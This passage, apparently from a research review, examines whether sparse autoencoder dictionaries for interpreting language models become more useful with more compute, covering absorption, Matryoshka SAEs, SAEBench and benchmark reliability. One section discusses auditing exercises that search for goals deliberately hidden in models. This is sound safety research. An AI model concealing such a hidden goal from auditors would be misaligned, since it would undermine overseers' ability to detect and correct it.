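Whether this happens in real dictionaries depends on α and β, which nobody has measured directly. The researchers considered two ways to estimate α. One uses how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, where frequency fell with rank at exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), which would make α negative, between about −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive β would then be large enough to avoid the problem. The same is true if α is 0, the value Zipf's law gives. However, the firing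 frequencies may make α look too small, because if several latents divide up a common feature, each fires less often than the feature occurs.

The other estimate uses exponents from language model scaling laws, which might reflect how often a model needs each feature. This gives an α of 0.07 to 0.34, though the researchers call the estimate highly speculative.

To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the error was still falling slowly at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. That is smaller than either estimate of α from language models, so dictionaries would be in the harmful regime if real features had this shape. But all points on a hollow sphere have the same strength, while real features vary in strength. When the researchers let the strength vary, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, by which point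 the SAE had learned a positive and a negative latent for each axis. They consider this the best argument that curved features don't cause the problem in practice.

Real dictionaries also show little sign of hundreds of latents covering one small curved shape. If they did this, many latents would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Few did in Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in one with 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead. Near-identical latents were more common in an SAE for an image model, Inception-v1, but they might have been simple duplicates.

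The paper leaves the question open. Its results make it unlikely that curved features take up most of a dictionary with a few hundred thousand latents. They are weaker evidence about dictionaries with 34 million latents, because the harm in the model grows with width.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

If training for sparsity causes splitting and absorption, changing the training objective might prevent them. Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, do this by making smaller dictionaries inside the large one work on their own. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B in four steps:

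1. They put the latents in a fixed order and defined five nested groups, namely the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536.
2. For each batch, they ran the encoder once and kept the largest activations, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.
3. They reconstructed each activation vector five times, using only the latents in one group each time.
4. They added the five squared errors and trained the SAE to reduce the total, along with the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

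The first 2,048 latents are trained to reconstruct every token by themselves, so they tend to learn general features, while the later ones can specialise.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the general latent for S is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. If both fire on "short", the first group's reconstruction lacks only the specific feature, and its squared error is 1. If the later latent has absorbed the general feature, the first group reconstructs neither feature, and its error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the token perfectly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds at least 1 to the total loss whenever "short" occurs, which offsets the benefit of one fewer active latent.

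The protection applies only when the two latents enter at different stages. If both are among the first 2,048, no smaller group depends on the general latent firing, and absorption is as beneficial as before. More groups would separate more pairs of latents but take longer to train.

The table compares Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries with the same width and 40 active latents.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
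|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

This is a large reduction in absorption for a small increase in error. The Matryoshka dictionary reconstructs less accurately and takes 50% longer to train, so a laboratory that relied on scaling curves would reject it. Its latents had directions less similar to one another, which suggests less merging, and its automated interpretation scores were about as good as BatchTopK's.

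A smaller experiment shows the effect on one concept. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had latents for both names, but its female-words latent still fired on them.

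Matryoshka training can also replace the usual practice of training several dictionaries and choosing the best width. The five group sizes add up to 118,784 latents, so training five separate dictionaries of those widths on the same tokens would take about 1.8 times as much computation as training the widest one alone. The Matryoshka version takes about 1.5 times as long to train as that single dictionary.

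Bussmann and colleagues argue that the problems of scaling SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. They found that Matryoshka dictionaries mostly kept or improved their benchmark scores as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts that the design greatly reduces splitting, absorption and merging, but argues that it does not eliminate them and that the latents still need to be less redundant and more stable. Narayanaswamy and colleagues reduced absorption in Matryoshka SAEs further in their masking experiments, which implies that some had remained.

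Google DeepMind trained the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2* with the Matryoshka method, which should put the most general latents first. McDougall and colleagues used this ordering to initialise their multi-layer dictionaries from the first latents of each single-layer SAE. The release includes SAEs trained from extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at selected layers, so outside researchers can test how much these dictionaries depend on the seed. They could not do this with the first *Gemma Scope*, because every SAE in it started from the same seed, as the team told Paulo and Belrose.

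### A fault or a choice of resolution

Splitting is mostly a choice of resolution. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, the latent for words beginning with L had split into one for capital letters and one for lower case. Chanin and colleagues did not see this as a problem, because both latents were easy to find and some researchers would want the distinction. Eleven latents for San Francisco are similarly useful to someone studying what a model knows about the city, but someone who only wants to detect mentions of it has to find all eleven, and a laboratory has to pay to explain each one.

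Absorption is a fault at any resolution, because the general latent appears to detect a concept but misses some cases. Merging is harder to judge. A "blue square" latent is accurate if the model treats blue squares as a single thing and misleading if it handles colour and shape separately, but the dictionary alone can't show which it does.

A Matryoshka dictionary lets researchers choose the level of detail after training. They can read the first 2,048 latents for an overview and later groups for more detail. Extra width does less harm because the dictionary keeps its general latents, but this doesn't make the later latents more valuable. If most of them divide known subjects more finely, a laboratory still has to decide whether the detail is worth the extra compute.

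## Whether usefulness rises with compute

The value of finer detail depends on what people can do with it. This is hard to measure because nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check a dictionary against. Templeton and colleagues had to use the training loss as a proxy, and in 2025 McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure of quality.

Researchers measure usefulness indirectly. Some score the latents, for example by how well a description predicts when a latent fires. Others use tasks with known answers, such as classifying texts or finding a goal deliberately hidden in a model. Tasks measure usefulness more directly, but few studies have varied dictionary size while keeping the task fixed.

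### OpenAI's measures of latent quality

Gao and colleagues used three measures besides reconstruction, mostly on GPT-2 small. The first, probe loss, tests whether a dictionary has latents for concepts people expect to find. They collected 61 datasets that each divide text into two classes, for example by sentiment. For each dataset, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent separately and recorded the lowest cross-entropy. With balanced classes, a classifier that always predicts 50% scores 0.69 and a perfect one scores 0. The test needs little compute, but it relies on the model using the same categories as the researchers.

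"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measures how well latents can be explained by using automatically generated token patterns. The procedure finds the shortest ending of a passage that still activates the latent to at least half strength, then replaces tokens with padding to see which ones matter. One latent's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so they hardly described the latent.

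The remaining measure is how widely a latent affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues switched off one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible output token at 16 positions. If v is the list of changes, the share of outputs affected is

(‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)² / (length of v)

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a latent changes only one output out of four, v is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the share is 1/4. If it changes all four equally, the share is 1. The measure assumes that a real feature has a few specific effects. Latents scored between 10% and 14%, while single numbers in the residual stream scored 60%.

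All three measures generally improved as dictionaries became wider. Raising k, the number of active latents, improved probe loss and made latents' effects on outputs more specific, but it also made latents harder to explain with token patterns. At k = 512, probe loss and specificity got worse again. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have only 768 numbers, so a description with 512 active latents is hardly sparse. Changing k takes far less compute than widening a dictionary, so a laboratory should tune k before widening the dictionary.

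For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, probe loss improved throughout training, although the training never used the probes' labels. This is direct evidence that more training compute can produce latents that match human concepts better. However, Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy, and they fitted no scaling law to it, so we can't say how much each doubling of compute improves it.

They also tested explanation and reconstruction together. They predicted each latent's activation from its token patterns alone, decoded the predictions, and replaced GPT-2 small's real activations with the result. A dictionary does well on this test only if its latents are both explainable and important to the model's predictions. The explanations captured more of the model than statistics on which token tends to follow which, and wider dictionaries with fewer active latents did better. This is perhaps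 the closest published measure to the share of a model that people can explain, but it covers one layer of a small model, and the token patterns can't express abstract concepts.

### Flat scores in a growing dictionary

On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but automated interpretation scores changed little. Those scores describe individual latents, so using more compute to train a wider dictionary can still produce more clear latents in total. If half the latents are clear at every width, a dictionary 16 times as wide has 16 times as many clear latents.

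The number of clear latents seems to scale better with compute than reconstruction error does. If width grows with compute C as C^0.61, as in OpenAI's trend for GPT-4, doubling the compute would add about 53% more clear latents. The number of distinct concepts would grow more slowly, because some of these latents are near-duplicates or divide the same subject more finely.

### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored over 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. They trained dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The table shows how five of the measures changed with width on Gemma.

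| Measure | What a good score requires | Change from 4,000 to 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well from the reconstructions | Generally better |
| Automated interpretation | Descriptions predict when latents fire | Generally better |
| Sparse probing | One latent is enough to detect a labelled concept | Little difference |
| Absorption | General latents fire on all the cases they should | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
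| Spurious correlation removal | Switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on, for example, gender | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka |

The other three measures test whether researchers can change one thing in a model without affecting others. In RAVEL, for example, they copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. Unlearning tests whether the model loses knowledge of biology but keeps other knowledge when researchers force certain latents to negative values whenever they fire. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one class, such as a profession, affects only the classifier for that class.

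Karvonen and colleagues trained every dictionary on the same amount of data, so the widest took about 16 times as much compute as the narrowest. With more compute, most designs had better reconstruction and clearer latents but more absorption. Insufficient training may explain part of the increase in absorption, because wider dictionaries need more tokens to converge.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting makes wider dictionaries worse at removing spurious correlations. Switching off 20 latents also removes a smaller share of a wide dictionary than of a narrow one, which could also explain the decline. But the decline remained when they switched off other numbers of latents, from 5 to 500.

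Karvonen and colleagues also measured progress during training, using dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. Many scores were close to their final values after 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run, so the remaining 90% of the training compute improved them only slightly. They caution that a small numerical gain can reflect a large difference in quality, and that wider dictionaries may benefit more from long training.

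Reconstruction accuracy predicted the other scores poorly. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed less accurately than TopK ones at the same sparsity, yet did best on five of the eight measures. The original ReLU design was the worst at preserving the model's predictions, but it was the best at detecting concepts with a single latent when it had 65,000 latents and more than 200 were active. The results also depended on the subject model. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka design had no advantage in removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly.

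### How reliable the benchmark is

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He argues that even without known correct answers, a good score should rise during training, stay nearly the same when someone repeats the test, and differ between dictionaries by more than its noise.

To measure the noise, he scored one Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. The table shows how large the difference between two dictionaries' scores must be to be reliable at the 95% level when each is tested once.

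| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries of 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and constructed a perfect dictionary for comparison. On spurious correlation removal, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting, which switches off 10 latents. With 500 switched off, better dictionaries tended to score worse (the rank correlation between quality and score was −0.64). Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with quality at that test's standard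 setting. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on both tests fell during training when 500 latents were switched off.

SAEBench's result on spurious correlations is therefore weak evidence both that wider dictionaries are worse and that Matryoshka dictionaries improve with width. Its result on absorption is better supported. Chanin's audit did not cover that test, but the earlier first-letter experiments also found more absorption in wider dictionaries.

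Sparse probing scores tracked the true quality of the artificial dictionaries, but the test became too easy. With 16 latents, almost every trained dictionary detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between a dictionary's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Nearly identical scores on an easy test can therefore hide real differences between dictionaries, including any that came from extra compute.

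### Probing and steering against simpler methods

A dictionary can improve with compute and still do worse than a method that uses almost none. The 113 datasets in the more reliable version of sparse probing come from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared SAE probes with ordinary ones. They tested whether SAE probes had an advantage where ordinary probes might struggle: with few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression in all three cases. This agrees with Google DeepMind's result on harmful intent and covers many more tasks.

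Other studies have found an advantage for SAE classifiers, and the choice of baseline explains at least part of the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one favourable study compared SAE classifiers with classifiers that read only the activation on the last token, although information about a text may be spread over many tokens. The apparent advantage of SAE probes that pooled several tokens shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to combine.

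*AxBench* (2025) tests concept detection and steering on synthetic text. A language model writes two responses to an instruction, an ordinary one and one that brings in a given concept. For the second, it is prompted to avoid words from the concept's definition, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising those words. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, including prompting and difference-in-means for steering. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the result to the model's activations.

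Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results underrate SAEs. When they used labelled data to select and describe the latents, SAE steering nearly matched the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that finetunes a small number of added weights. They also found that successful steering may not require very sparse dictionaries. Their improvement came from choosing latents better, not from training a wider dictionary. It also required labels, which removes one of a dictionary's main advantages over a probe or steering vector.

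Lamsiyah and colleagues compared methods for controlling the language of a model's output. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. But the best settings used different layers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the SAE caused.

Successful steering does not guarantee understanding either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a steering direction that combined two parts. The first carried information about the concept but had no effect on the output, and the second affected the output but was normally inactive. Together, they changed the model's answer by a route it did not ordinarily use. Even if a wider dictionary steers a model better, researchers still have to check whether its latents describe how the model normally works.

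### Finding a hidden goal

Auditing exercises, in which people or AI agents look for a model's hidden goal, are closer than probing to what safety researchers want from interpretability. An auditor has to form the right hypothesis, whereas a probe only has to detect a concept that somebody has already named.

In the exercise that Sam Marks worked on, searching the training data was a good alternative to SAEs. In Anthropic's automated version, an SAE did not reliably help the agents, and it had no latent for the idea that connected the model's habits. A wider dictionary might have had one, and so might one of the same width trained on more of the relevant text. These exercises compared tools rather than dictionary sizes, so they do not show whether extra width would have helped. McDougall and colleagues list the use of SAEs in such exercises among the open problems for *Gemma Scope 2*.

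Testing whether wider dictionaries help investigators would take many audits. Suppose investigators succeed 50% of the time with a narrow dictionary and 70% with a wide one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 90 audits per dictionary. The audits should cover many models, because 90 audits of one model might only show that the wider dictionary happened to have a latent for that model's particular goal. Agents could run this many audits, which would be impractical for teams of people.

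### Dictionaries with random parts

Even a clear rise in scores might not come from learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three kinds of control dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that detect each latent stay random, while the directions and activation thresholds learn.
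- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can learn, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

The table gives the paper's main comparisons with ordinary dictionaries. It combines two designs and several sparsity levels, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
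| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.90 | 0.88 | not quoted | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.70 | not quoted | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging. A dictionary of random directions detected labelled concepts as well as a trained one, so a good probing score does not show that a dictionary's directions are meaningful.

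The soft-frozen results are less surprising than they look, because a soft-frozen latent can still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value equals 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random starting direction and u is a direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose u freely, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. In Gemma 2 2B, where activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The dictionaries with fully frozen parts are stricter controls, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL.

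Chance also affects comparisons between widths. The paper notes that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by accident. If the strength of accidental matches follows a bell curve, the best of 4,096 latents lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 65,536 about 4.3. A probing score based on the best latent could therefore rise with width even for random dictionaries. The paper tested only one width per subject model, so it doesn't show whether the gap between trained and random dictionaries grows with width. That gap would be better evidence for scale than the trained dictionary's score alone.

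The paper also found large differences between designs of the same width on artificial data with 3,200 features. When all the features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK dictionary recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43%, far more than the other three designs. All four reconstructed the activations about equally well, so reconstruction did not reveal this difference. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

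*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the subject model instead of the dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the result more narrowly than the title does, as similar average scores in several of the settings tested. The scores are probably similar because even an untrained transformer passes on information about which tokens it has read, so a dictionary can learn latents for particular words, which are easy to explain. This weakens the favourable scaling law for the number of clear latents, because some of them may describe the text rather than anything the model has learned.

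### An experiment that would answer the question

A decisive experiment would measure success on a fixed set of tasks as the budget grows, and give every method the same budgets. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose tasks with known answers.** Researchers train hidden goals, false beliefs and unusual habits into many copies of a model. Some of the concepts involved should be common in the dictionaries' training text and others very rare, because rare concepts are where extra width should help most.
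2. **Train dictionaries over a wide range of compute.** Each budget gets the best available design, width and number of tokens, with several random seeds.
3. **Add controls.** Each budget also gets a dictionary with a frozen random encoder or decoder. When researchers change a latent, they keep the original reconstruction error in the activation. Otherwise, a wide dictionary could look better only because its reconstructions do less damage.
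4. **Give other methods equal budgets.** These include probes, language models trained to explain activations, and agents that only read the model's outputs. Some agents should also get a small dictionary and spend the rest of the money on a longer investigation.
5. **Plot success against total cost.** The total includes collecting activations, training, explaining latents, running agents and paying people.

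The comparison depends heavily on the number of questions, because a dictionary takes a lot of compute to train but little to reuse. Training a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B took about 4.5 × 10^19 operations. If a probe needs 1,000 example passages of 100 tokens each, written by a model with 70 billion parameters and then read by Gemma, it takes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. By this rough estimate, training the dictionary took as much compute as making probes for about 2,800 concepts. The dictionary would need to answer more questions than that to take less compute than probes, because the estimate leaves out the compute for explaining and searching its latents.

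The training itself is affordable. If a laboratory trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^22 operations, with three seeds each, their widths would probably range from about 20,000 to 5 million latents, based on OpenAI's trend. Training all 15 dictionaries would take about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly half as many as Gemma Scope. At the H100 speed and price assumed earlier, that is about 23,000 processor-hours and $58,000. Preparing the models and running hundreds of audits might well cost more than the training.

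The number of tasks limits how much growth in understanding the experiment can measure. If understanding grew in proportion to compute, it would grow 10,000-fold across a 10,000-fold range of compute. With 1,000 tasks, the number solved can rise at most from 1 to 1,000, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.75. If the smallest dictionary already solves 100, the largest exponent the test can detect is 0.25. The set therefore needs many tasks that are too hard for small dictionaries, or every method will appear to have diminishing returns.

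Several existing studies contain parts of this experiment:

| Study | Known answers | Dictionary sizes | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 61 labelled datasets | Many widths, mostly on GPT-2 small | Strong alternatives to SAEs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Labelled concepts | A 16-fold range, plus Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents | Equal budgets for other methods |
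| Chanin | 16,384 artificial features | One width for the artificial features | A range of widths |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Labelled concepts and 3,200 artificial features | One width for each subject model | A range of widths |

Chanin also cites tests on models that play chess and Othello, where results can be checked against the position on the board. These models are real trained networks and need little compute, but they represent far fewer concepts than a language model, so widening the dictionary might soon stop revealing new ones.

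Anthropic's automated audits come closest to the tasks in the proposed experiment. They used a real language model with a known hidden goal, and agents can repeat the investigation many times. A laboratory could extend them by adding more hidden goals, using dictionaries of several sizes and giving each agent a fixed budget.
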